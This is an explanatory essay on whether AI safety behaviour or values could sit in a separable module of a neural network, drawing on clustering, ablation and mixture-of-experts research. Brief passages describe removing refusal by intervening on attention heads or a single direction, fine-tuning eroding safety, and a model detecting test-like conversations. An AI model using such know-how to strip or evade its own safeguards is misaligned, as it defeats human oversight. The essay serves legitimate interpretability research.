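# Can values or safety behaviour live in a separate module of a neural network?

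## What would count as a module for safety?

A module is a part of a system that has its own function and only limited interaction with the rest. Engineers divide most complicated machines into modules, partly so that an inspector can check a car's brakes without understanding its radio. Neural networks, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are harder to inspect this way. Developers design the general architecture, but training determines what each part does, and nobody can look up which part stops a model from helping someone poison a person.

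A module for safety would be a distinct region of the network that holds the model's values or produces its safety behaviour, and that people could find, test and protect separately from the rest. Safety behaviour here means what a model does to avoid causing harm, which includes refusing, warning and staying within its authority. There may be no such module, there may be one that nobody has found, or developers may be able to build one. Whether the idea makes sense depends a good deal on what one means by a module and what one hopes to find in it.

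### How a network processes text

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The output is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the network's outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still depend on the input.

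Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of these models that most work on their internals now uses. Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*. A layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. The stream itself does no processing. After three layers it is simply a sum:

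h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

Here h₀ is the token's original vector. Each a is the output of an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens. Each m is the output of a feed-forward sublayer, which works on one token at a time and often retrieves facts.

Every layer writes to one shared channel, the residual stream, and every later layer can read from it. Two components can still write to the stream without interacting if they use different *directions* or different *subspaces* (sets of directions). The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

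Single neurons are usually the wrong place to look for a function. Many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

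### Mixture-of-experts models

In a *dense* network, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward sublayer with many parallel subnetworks, called *experts*, and runs only a few of them for each token. The name is misleading, since nothing in the design makes an expert specialise in any subject.

A small learned component, the *router*, does the selecting. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix to get one score per expert, and keeps the few highest. A function called softmax then converts the surviving scores into positive weights g that add up to one. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the layer's output as

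y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is zero for every expert that the router did not select.

Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, runs 2 of 8 experts per token. Suppose the router gives a token the scores 0.3, −1.2, 2.0, 0.1, −0.5, 1.0, 0.4 and −2.0. Experts 3 and 6 have the highest scores, 2.0 and 1.0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The output is 0.73·E₃(x) + 0.27·E₆(x), and the other six experts contribute nothing. The next token may go to a different pair. The same token may also go to a different pair in the next layer, because each layer has its own router and experts. The attention sublayers process every token regardless of the routing.

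### Four senses of "module"

In one sense, those eight experts give the model eight modules per layer, but "module" has several meanings. Cognitive science has had the same problem. In the encyclopedia entry *Modularity*, Samuels (2026) observes that research programmes with different aims use the word for different sorts of component. For neural networks, four senses are worth distinguishing.

A *structural* module is a group of neurons with dense or strong connections to each other and sparse or weak ones to the rest of the network. An investigator can find it from the weights alone, without knowing what the group does. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that some networks trained to classify images contain such groups.

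A *functional* module is a part whose removal takes away one function and leaves the others largely intact. The standard test is *ablation*, which means switching the part off and seeing what changes. A stricter test, from the study of brain injuries, is the *double dissociation*, where damage to one part impairs the first function and spares the second, and damage to another part does the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) distinguishes *dissociable* functions, which can fail with little effect on other functions, from *localised* functions, which are carried out by a small, identifiable part. A localised function need not be dissociable, since the same circuitry may serve several functions.

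*From Concepts to Components* (2025) uses "module" in roughly the functional sense. It identifies ten attention heads (units that work in parallel inside attention sublayers) in each of several chat models and calls them a "safety module" because a negative intervention on those heads makes the models comply with harmful requests. That result alone meets half of the functional test, which also requires that the intervention leave the model's other behaviour intact.

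An *architectural* module is a part of the network that the designer set aside in advance. MoE experts are examples, and so are adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers attach to a finished model. The term describes only the network's design, not what the part learns during training.

An *encapsulated* module cannot use information held elsewhere while it works. The classic example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so the process that produces the illusion seems unable to use what the viewer knows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor considered this property, *informational encapsulation*, the most important of his nine marks of a mental module.

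A part can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a small network from two modules of 25 neurons and showed each module its own handwritten digit. Each had to recognise its digit, and the right answer also depended on whether the other digit was odd or even, so the two needed to exchange about one bit of information. Béna and Goodman wired each module densely inside and varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were actually present. The usual measure of structural modularity is then

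Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which runs from 0, when the modules are fully connected, to 0.5, when nothing links them. At Q above 0.4, with fewer than about one in nine of the possible links in place, one might expect a clean division of labour. The modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q came close to its maximum. By architecture and by structure this network has two modules, and by function it barely has any.

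Conversely, two functions can be separable even when no group of neurons belongs to either. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied small networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, including a type in which most neurons contribute to several tasks. For two unrelated tasks, they first assigned individual neurons to one task or the other and ablated each set, which gave a double dissociation score of 0.00. When they instead searched for subspaces of the activations and ablated those, the score rose to 0.47. A search that only sorted neurons into groups would have missed this separation.

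Encapsulation is awkward to apply to a transformer. An MoE expert uses only its input vector and its own weights, so it technically meets the definition, but this barely limits the information it can use. Its input comes from the residual stream, which every earlier layer has written to. That vector could contain whatever the network has already worked out about the user, the request, or whether the conversation looks like a test.

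### Hazardous knowledge, refusal and values

"Safety", like "module", needs to be defined. Suppose someone asks a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen. *Hazardous knowledge* is information that could help someone do serious harm, such as the laboratory details that would make the answer useful, regardless of what the model tends to do with it. *Refusal* is declining the request. *Values* are the standing preferences and dispositions that guide the model's choices across many situations. They might lead it to decline this request, warn a different user about a leaking gas canister, and report its own mistake unprompted.

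Any of these can be present without the others. A model that never learned the laboratory details may try to help but give useless answers. A model that has learned them may refuse a blunt request but answer the same request inside a short story, which would suggest that the refusal is a trained habit more than a settled preference.

Experiments also show that refusing is different from preventing harm. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) scores the two separately, checking for refusal with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and using a second model to judge whether the content is harmful. Adding a single direction to the residual stream made models refuse harmless instructions, which protects nobody. Recognising harm is also a separate step from refusing. In one multilingual MoE model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the signal separating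 harmful from harmless requests peaked around layer 9, while the change that accompanied a refusal kept growing into the late layers and pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

So an answer for one of the three may not hold for the others. Hazardous knowledge has a fairly definite subject matter, so a designer can imagine keeping it in one place. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes an architecture that tries to do this by putting hazardous material in experts that developers remove before they release the model. Refusal is a narrow, recognisable act, and a small mechanism might be enough to produce it. Values affect what the model does in nearly every situation, so it isn't obvious which single function should disappear when a supposed values module is switched off. Some doubt that a values module is a coherent idea at all, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejected a "special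 extra conscience module" in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008).

### What a separate part would be good for

A small safety module would be easier to inspect and test thoroughly than a whole model. Developers could also update it without retraining the underlying model, which is why *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) puts safety behaviour in its own parameters.

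Protection from later training may be the strongest reason to want a separate safety module. Companies routinely fine-tune published models, which means training them further on their own data, and this can weaken safety behaviour even when the data are harmless. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models on tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. The share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose by 7.7 percentage points on average. They then attached a safety adapter, extracted once for each model and reused across the tasks, and the share fell by 11.5 points from its level after fine-tuning, with almost no loss of accuracy on the tasks. The adapter still needed a light recalibration for each fine-tuned model, but this took much less work than repeating the safety training every time.

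Being separately auditable is a stronger requirement than any of these. An auditor can test any component with a clear boundary in isolation, but the audit is useful only if finding the component safe is evidence that the whole system is safe.

Safe components can combine into an unsafe system. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this for systems that combine capabilities. Suppose a forbidden outcome f requires capabilities u₁ and u₂ together. An agent with only u₁ cannot reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, so each passes its own safety check, but the two together can reach f. Spera concedes that the mathematics is minimal and the phenomenon old, but the condition behind it is common. Of the recorded multi-tool tasks Spera examined, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. The proof concerns agents and tools, not regions inside one network,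 but it rules out any general principle that safe parts make a safe whole.

Specialists in system safety go further. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) holds that safety can only be determined by looking at all the components working together in their environment, including people. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that calling a component safe is almost meaningless without specifying the context in which it will be used. These claims seem too strong if they mean that checking individual components is worthless. Engineers verify components against stated assumptions about the rest of the system, and the results are valid as long as those assumptions hold.

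A safety module would depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that nothing bypasses the module. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes this an explicit requirement for robots, where every plan or command must pass through the safety layer before it reaches the motors. The second is that the module receives the same kind of input in use as it did in the test. Inside a transformer that input is the residual stream, so further training of the earlier layers could invalidate an audit even if the audited module's weights did not change.

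*Safin-1.5* avoids the problem for hazardous knowledge. Its developers train the full model, then cut out the hazardous experts and run their attacks and checks on the version that users get. The audit covers the whole deployed model, so nobody has to reason from a part to the whole. This works because the developers want to remove the hazardous experts, whereas a component that held the model's values would have to stay in.

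## Do ordinary networks divide into modules as they train?

Training adjusts a dense network's weights to improve its outputs, without requiring the network to keep its functions separate. The network might still divide into modules, and an auditor might then be able to find the one responsible for safety, even though nobody designed the model to have one. Researchers have looked for structural modules by searching the weights for clusters, and for functional modules by switching off parts of a network. Most of them worked with small image classifiers, where both searches take little compute.

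### Finding clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a trained network as a graph. Every neuron is a node, and two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The aim is to sort the neurons into clusters with strong edges inside and weak edges between. The score for any such sorting is its *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

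n-cut = Σ W(X, rest) / vol(X)

The sum runs over the clusters. W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that lead out of cluster X. The volume, vol(X), adds up the edge strengths of each neuron in X, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice. A low n-cut means that the edges between clusters are weak compared with those inside them.

For example, a network might have neurons A1 and B1 in one layer and A2 and B2 in the next. The edges A1–A2 and B1–B2 have strength 8, and the edges A1–B2 and B1–A2 have strength 1. Each neuron's edges total 9, so any pair has a volume of 18. With the clusters {A1, A2} and {B1, B2}, edges of total strength 2 lead out of each cluster, so the n-cut is 2/18 + 2/18, or about 0.22. With {A1, B2} and {B1, A2}, the n-cut is 16/18 + 16/18, or about 1.78. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that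 leads outside it, which is 11% for the good division and 89% for the bad one.

A real network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues used *spectral clustering*, which uses linear algebra to find a good division, though not always the best. The method uses a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, I − D⁻¹A, where A lists the edge strength between every pair of neurons and D lists each neuron's total edge strength. It finds the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) These eigenvectors give each neuron k coordinates, which place neurons with strong mutual connections close together. A standard procedure called k-means then sorts the neurons into k clusters.

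In the four-neuron example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0. Its eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, so it can't be used to divide them. The next smallest eigenvalue is 2/9, and its eigenvector has the value +1 for A1 and A2 and −1 for B1 and B2, which gives the good division.

A layer with a few large weights and many tiny ones tends to fall into clusters wherever the large weights happen to be, so a network can have a low n-cut even if training hasn't organised it. To account for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled copies, and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut. They made 50 copies of most networks and 100 of the largest, and normally looked for 12 clusters.

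### How clustered trained networks are

The table shows the share of connection strength that leads outside a cluster, converted from some of the scores that Filan and colleagues report. Pruning deletes the weakest weights, here up to 90% of them, and dropout switches off random neurons during training.

| Network and task | Trained | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 84% | 85% |
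| The same, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| The same, with dropout and pruned | 70% | 77% |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits, pruned | 87% | 84% |
| Larger convolutional (VGG), small photographs | 68% | 32% |
| The same, with dropout and pruned | 53% | 66% |
| VGG-16, large photographs (ImageNet) | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, large photographs (ImageNet) | 34% | 35% |

The fully connected networks were more clustered than all 50 copies with their weights shuffled, whether or not they were pruned or trained with dropout. When training also penalised large weights, the results became erratic. Small convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, were never more clustered than all their shuffled copies once pruned. The larger convolutional network for small photographs was reliably more clustered than all its copies only with both dropout and pruning. After ordinary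 training, it was far less clustered than its shuffled copies. All six ImageNet networks were slightly more clustered than at least 99 of their 100 copies.

In the ResNet-50 row, only a third of the connection strength leaves a cluster, but the share is almost the same after the weights are shuffled. The low figure must therefore come mostly from the network's design and its mix of large and small weights. Training lowered it by about half a percentage point.

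The effect is real but small. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It divided pruned networks into four clusters, and about half of the connection strength crossed between clusters, compared with roughly 60% in untrained networks. It also warns that people could be falsely assured of safety if they mistake a little transparency for a lot. The result also depends on the number of clusters. When Filan and colleagues used only two, none of their 40 pruned networks divided more cleanly than its shuffled copies. Separating safety from everything else would also be a two-way split, although presumably a very uneven one.

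Clustering seems to accompany learning, and adjusting a network's weights does not automatically produce it. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. The networks that could not learn the labels were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. When the training set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clustered than every one of their shuffled copies.

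They also tried to induce clustering. They put two digits side by side in one image and asked for the last digit of their sum, so that a network could benefit from processing each half separately and then combining the results. As a control, they used pairs of digits from the same class and asked only for that class. The network was more clustered than every shuffled copy of itself in all 20 comparisons on the sums, and in 13 of 20 on the control. In absolute terms, though, the networks that computed sums were not consistently more clustered than the control networks. In another experiment, they trained networks on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines, expecting separate regions to handle each kind of image. These networks were less clustered than networks trained on lines alone.

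If networks separate computations mainly when those computations don't depend on each other, then safety behaviour is unlikely to separate on its own, because deciding whether to help with a request uses most of what the network has computed about the request.

### Whether the clusters do anything

The graph ignores the sign of each weight, so weights of −8 and 8 produce the same edge, although one suppresses the next neuron and the other excites it. It also contains no information about the data or about which neurons are active together. Béna and Goodman had already shown, with a pair of sparsely linked modules, that a network can be strongly divided in structure while its parts specialise only weakly, so the clusters needed a direct test.

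Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) did this for a range of image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They compared each cluster's neurons in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. They called a cluster *important* if switching it off hurt accuracy unusually badly, and *coherent* if its neurons appeared to work on the same thing, for instance because a single artificial image could strongly excite all of them.

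Important clusters turned up more often than chance would predict, but results for the average cluster were mixed. In VGG-16, switching off a cluster did more damage on average than switching off a random group of neurons, but in a smaller version trained on small images it did less. Clusters often responded together to some visual feature of the input, but they hardly ever specialised in a class, such as dogs or trucks. On one measure they were even less class-specific than random neurons. The clusters therefore did not match the categories the network was trained to output. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a cluster for "refuse" or "warn", since those are also categories of output.

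Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, offer a possible explanation. Two neurons can be similar *upstream*, meaning that they respond to the same inputs, or *downstream*, meaning that changing either one has similar effects on the output or on the network's error. Lange and colleagues trained 249 small networks on handwritten digits and clustered the same neurons by eight measures, four of each kind. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures. But the upstream measures agreed little with the downstream ones, and training reduced this disagreement only slightly.

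An auditor looking for a safety module would therefore have to decide whether to look for neurons that respond to dangerous requests or neurons that cause refusals, since the two may not form the same cluster. The multilingual model in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* showed a similar separation between recognising harm and refusing.

Lange and colleagues also cast doubt on one of the more encouraging results about weights, Filan and colleagues' finding that dropout made networks more clustered. Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons, but it greatly increased their modularity scores. Because dropout randomly disables neurons during training, networks develop near-copies of them, and these near-copies cluster together. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain the earlier finding. If so, part of that effect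 has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense.

It may be better to look for modules among a network's weights than among its neurons. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compare neurons to wires, because two functions can send signals through the same neuron while using different weights to compute. They therefore looked for functional modules among the weights. After training a network, they froze it and trained a *mask*, a list that marks each weight as kept or deleted. They trained the mask to perform well on one chosen subtask, with a penalty for every weight kept. The kept weights are roughly the subnetwork that the subtask needs. Inverting the mask deletes that subnetwork and shows what the remaining weights can still do.

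By this test, networks do specialise. In a network that could add or multiply, the two operations shared many weights near the input and output and fewer in between. In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found weights that mattered almost exclusively to one class. Deleting the weights for aeroplanes left performance on the other classes nearly intact, and the network began to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Saha and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their search for subspaces found a separation that sorting neurons had missed.

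The networks were much worse at reusing a module when the same job came up twice. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. A single adder could have computed both, but the networks learned addition twice. One was a recurrent network, which processes its input in steps and could have used the same weights for each sum at different steps. Deleting its weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. Deleting the weights for the second sum had the reverse effect, so the two copies of addition were almost completely separate.

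Csordás and colleagues think this happens because it is hard for a network to learn to send data to a shared module when the same weights both carry and transform the data. They found a related pattern in a transformer trained to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Some combinations of words depended on their own separate weights, even though the same rules governed all the combinations.

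The double-addition result seems to me the most important one here for safety, although it comes from a toy problem.

A network that learns addition separately for each pair of inputs might also learn separate mechanisms for recognising a dangerous request in English, in computer code and in fiction. An auditor who thoroughly checked one of these mechanisms would learn little about the others.

### Language models

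These results don't settle whether chatbots divide into modules. Filan and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and today's large language models are more than a thousand times bigger. The graph is also harder to draw for a transformer. Its components pass information through the residual stream, so an investigator has to choose what counts as a connection between two neurons. The clearest results at this scale come from experiments that switch off parts of the network.

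In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) studied Mistral 7B, a dense language model. For each of 19 kinds of text, they ranked the feed-forward neurons by how much more active they were on that text than on general text. They then removed the top-ranked neurons until next-token accuracy on that text had fallen by about 20%. On average, they had to remove 3.4% of the neurons.

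Removing the neurons for physics, chemistry or biology left the model's accuracy on the other two subjects at 96% to 100% of its original level. Other removals affected performance beyond their targets. Removing the neurons for PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, cut the model's score on a professional medicine exam to 65% of its original level, a bigger loss than on the papers themselves. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, whereas removing the neurons chosen for the proceedings reduced it only to 78%. Removing the neurons for code improved the model's score in abstract algebra.

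Training may not fully explain the neat cases. Pochinkov and colleagues ran the same selection on an untrained copy of the model with random weights and found a similar pattern of overlaps between subjects. Some of the apparent specialisation must therefore come from differences between the texts, which will activate different neurons in any network. Training did adjust the pattern, mostly by reducing extreme overlaps between unlike subjects and preserving or increasing overlaps between similar ones.

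These experiments are also about subject matter, so they are most relevant to hazardous knowledge. They suggest that a model's knowledge of chemistry is partly separable from its knowledge of physics, which is mildly encouraging for removing a dangerous speciality. But a 20% drop in next-token accuracy is far from removing the knowledge, and a similar test on an image transformer became much less selective when the target was an 80% drop. The experiments do not identify neurons for refusal or values.

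Language models show duplication similar to what Csordás and colleagues found in toy networks. Researchers often explain a model's behaviour on a task by finding a *circuit*, a small subnetwork that reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether the circuit for one version of a task also works for another version. It reports seven pairs of versions, across GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in which neither version's circuit works for the other. One of the tasks is to work out who received something in a sentence about several people. In all three models, the circuit for sentences with people's names failed when letter labels replaced the names, and the circuit for sentences with letter labels failed on the names.

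A person would call that the same task, but the models apparently handle it with subnetworks too different for either to replace the other. So the awkward finding from small networks, that a function with a single name may have several implementations, carries over best. The finding that weights cluster slightly more than they would by chance has much less support at this scale.

### Training networks to be more modular

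If ordinary training doesn't divide a network into modules, developers can change the training. They usually add a penalty for connections between clusters to the quantity that training minimises.

Filan and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the eigenvalues used in spectral clustering. The smaller the second eigenvalue, the more easily a graph splits in two, and the third and fourth do the same for splits into three and four. Training can reduce these eigenvalues because they vary smoothly with the weights. In small digit classifiers, the penalty cut the share of connection strength leaving a cluster from 84% to 74% without reducing accuracy. But shuffled copies of the penalised networks averaged 68%, so the penalty had worked largely by changing the sizes of the weights and had done little to arrange them. In pruned networks, the penalty cut the share from 59% to 46%, and seven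 of ten networks had a lower share than all their shuffled copies, but accuracy on new images dropped from 93.4% to 89.6%.

A method that took less computation worked better. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, and multiplied the other weights by 0.6. They then trained the networks as usual. After pruning, 48% of the connection strength left a cluster, compared with 74% in ordinary networks, and accuracy was almost unchanged. The method had little effect on convolutional networks.

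*Brain-inspired modular training*, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, introduced, borrows from anatomy. Long nerve fibres cost a brain energy and space, so neurons that communicate a lot tend to be neighbours. Liu and colleagues assign each artificial neuron a position on a plane and minimise

loss = prediction error + λ Σ d|w|

where w is a weight, d is the distance it spans, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (a similar term covers the neurons' biases). During training they also swap the positions of neurons in the same layer whenever that shortens the connections. When they asked a network to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, it split into two separate halves that anyone can see in a drawing of the weights.

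The drop in performance varied with the task. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one of the formula tasks rose roughly tenfold, from a very low starting point. Modules that looked separate also did not always work independently. A network trained to add numbers in modular arithmetic, where totals wrap around as on a clock, grew three distinct branches. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the branches were voting on a common answer. Tiny changes to the starting weights also produced quite different layouts, so a map of one network may be of little use for understanding another.

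Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied a similar distance penalty to small networks that choose moves in a grid world. The networks developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement, which Soligo and colleagues confirmed by altering the modules' weights and watching how the agent moved. Performance fell moderately as the penalty grew.

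Two results from that experiment bear on safety. In one game, the agent had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. As the penalty on connections increased, the networks simplified their wiring partly by relying less on information about the obstacles, and they relied more on information about the goal. In another game, the agent had to go to the correct key of two. Both movement modules kept using the identity of the correct key however strong the penalty was, because neither could choose a move without it. Values may likewise matter to nearly every decision. If so, every other part of the network needs access to them, and a penalty on connections will either fail to isolate them or do damage by isolating them.

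Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, extended the approach to a language model. They measured *clusterability*, C, as the share of a layer's total squared weight that lies inside clusters. In the four-neuron example, C is 128/130, or about 0.98, because squaring makes the strong connections dominate. An ordinary network for classifying small photographs scored about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance gives 0.5, and Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored similarly. They then fixed the clusters in advance as arbitrary blocks of neurons and trained networks to minimise the prediction error minus λC.

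A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly while becoming completely clustered. The blocks in the photograph classifier specialised by class, unlike the spontaneous clusters that Hod and colleagues studied. One block was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. Golechha and colleagues raised the clusterability of each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small, a language model of about 124 million parameters, until performance began to suffer. The matrices leading into these layers could usually be clustered further than those leading out. After training with four blocks, the model could make most of its correct predictions on Wikipedia text with only one or two blocks switched on. A model trained the same way without the penalty needed three or four blocks for a large fraction of its correct predictions.

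This is the best evidence that a dense language model can become more modular without losing much, although GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards and the penalty wasn't applied to its attention sublayers. The penalty also encourages the network to form blocks without controlling what each block learns. A developer who wanted one block to hold safety behaviour would need a way to steer it there, such as gradient routing, which lets chosen data update only chosen parameters.

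## What do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise in?

A mixture-of-experts model has separate blocks, called experts, from the start, whereas Golechha and colleagues had to push GPT-2 into separate blocks during training. Whether the experts also have separate functions depends on what they learn, which researchers have disagreed about for years. Some found that experts specialise in particular tokens, some in grammar, and some in subjects such as biology or code. The answer matters most for hazardous knowledge. If experts divide by subject, an auditor might find the ones that hold knowledge about pathogens just by watching which experts the router selects.

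### Tokens, grammar or subjects

Chen, Deng and colleagues showed in 2022 that experts trained on synthetic data specialise in the clusters built into that data. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) point out in *MoE Routing Testbed* that specialisation is harder to judge on real text, because nobody knows in advance how the text should be divided among the experts.

Two early analyses of language models found little sign that experts specialise by subject. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, trained a family of MoE models with 650 million to 34 billion parameters and found that the router assigned tokens to experts mostly by the identity of the token. Context hardly mattered, so the word "bank" would go to much the same experts in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. These assignments formed early in training and then barely changed. Herbst and colleagues also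 count the 2024 report on Mixtral as evidence against specialisation by subject, since its developers found that routing followed syntax more than subject.

The developers of OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE came to the opposite view in the same year. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that texts from different domains activated markedly different sets of experts in OLMoE. DeepSeek's researchers switched off the top experts and measured how much performance fell, reasoning that a specialist is harder to replace. The unit of routing seems to matter too. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) reports that a router can produce weak specialisation by topic when it assigns whole sequences instead of single tokens.

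Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in training. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's experts stayed alike because of *sparse upcycling*, which starts every expert as a copy of the same trained dense layer. A more general cause is the way developers stop the router from overusing a few experts.

### How load balancing can prevent specialisation

Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts early on. Those experts then receive more training, which makes the router favour them more, and the rest of the layer goes to waste. Uneven use also slows the model down, because the experts usually sit on different chips and everything waits for the busiest one. Developers therefore add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give the usual form:

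L = N Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. With four experts and even routing, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is ¼, so L = 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, L = 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

The penalty for a given routing depends on how much text the developer averages over. Suppose a maths text uses only experts 1 and 2, in equal measure, and a piece of code uses only experts 3 and 4. For either text alone, L = 4 × 2 × (½ × ½) = 2, so the penalty pushes the router to spread the maths over all four experts. For both texts together, each expert handles a quarter of the tokens and L = 1, the minimum.

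Most open-source training software averaged expert use over the few sequences on a single processor, which often came from a single source. Qiu and colleagues trained models of up to 43 billion parameters both this way and with counts pooled across processors. Without pooling, few experts stood out for any subject and none handled more than 15% of the tokens in code or maths, whereas many handled over 20% of the maths tokens when the counts were pooled. Pooling also improved the models' performance, with a 15-billion-parameter model scoring 54% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 48% when the penalty covered only 16 sequences at a time.

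A wider average also includes more tokens, which might have helped just by making the counts less noisy. To check, Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty on a random sample of tokens from the whole pool, no larger than the narrow batch. Nearly all the improvement remained, so it came mostly from the variety of the text.

Falke and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a setting where they knew what a good division would look like. They used Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Their small model had 32 experts and ran four per token, so each language could have four experts to itself. They measured *routing purity*, the share of each expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. Across 98 configurations, the range of text that the penalty covered affected routing purity far more than the choice among four balancing methods.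 Capping the number of tokens an expert could accept, and dropping the excess, prevented specialisation. In a model with 9.6 billion parameters, balancing over more sequences again improved predictions, most of all on mathematics and scientific papers.

They also built a reference router that sent tokens to their own language's experts by rule. When the rule covered every token, the model predicted text worse than one that had learned its own routing. The model did best when the rule covered about half the tokens and the rest, such as digits, punctuation and names, could go to any expert. A strict division by domain was therefore not the best one, even with data this easy to separate.

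Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a mathematical reason why narrow balancing does harm. They write each token's vector as h = μ + ξ, where μ is the part that all tokens in the batch share and ξ is what distinguishes one token from another. In a simplified model, they prove that when a router nearly minimises the balancing penalty, its matrix P must satisfy

Pμ ≈ c(1, 1, …, 1)

for some number c. The shared part then raises every expert's score equally and has no effect on the choice. In a batch that is all maths, μ would include whatever marks the text as maths, and the penalty would train the router to ignore it. Qiu and colleagues think narrow balancing partly explains why the early studies found patterns among tokens and none among subjects.

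### Different descriptions of the same models

Training can't explain all of the disagreement, because three studies from 2026 describe OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B quite differently.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, studied these two models and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weight for each expert and listed the experts with the highest averages. They scored the overlap between two domains' lists by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78. The average score was about 0.87, so most domains used nearly the same experts.

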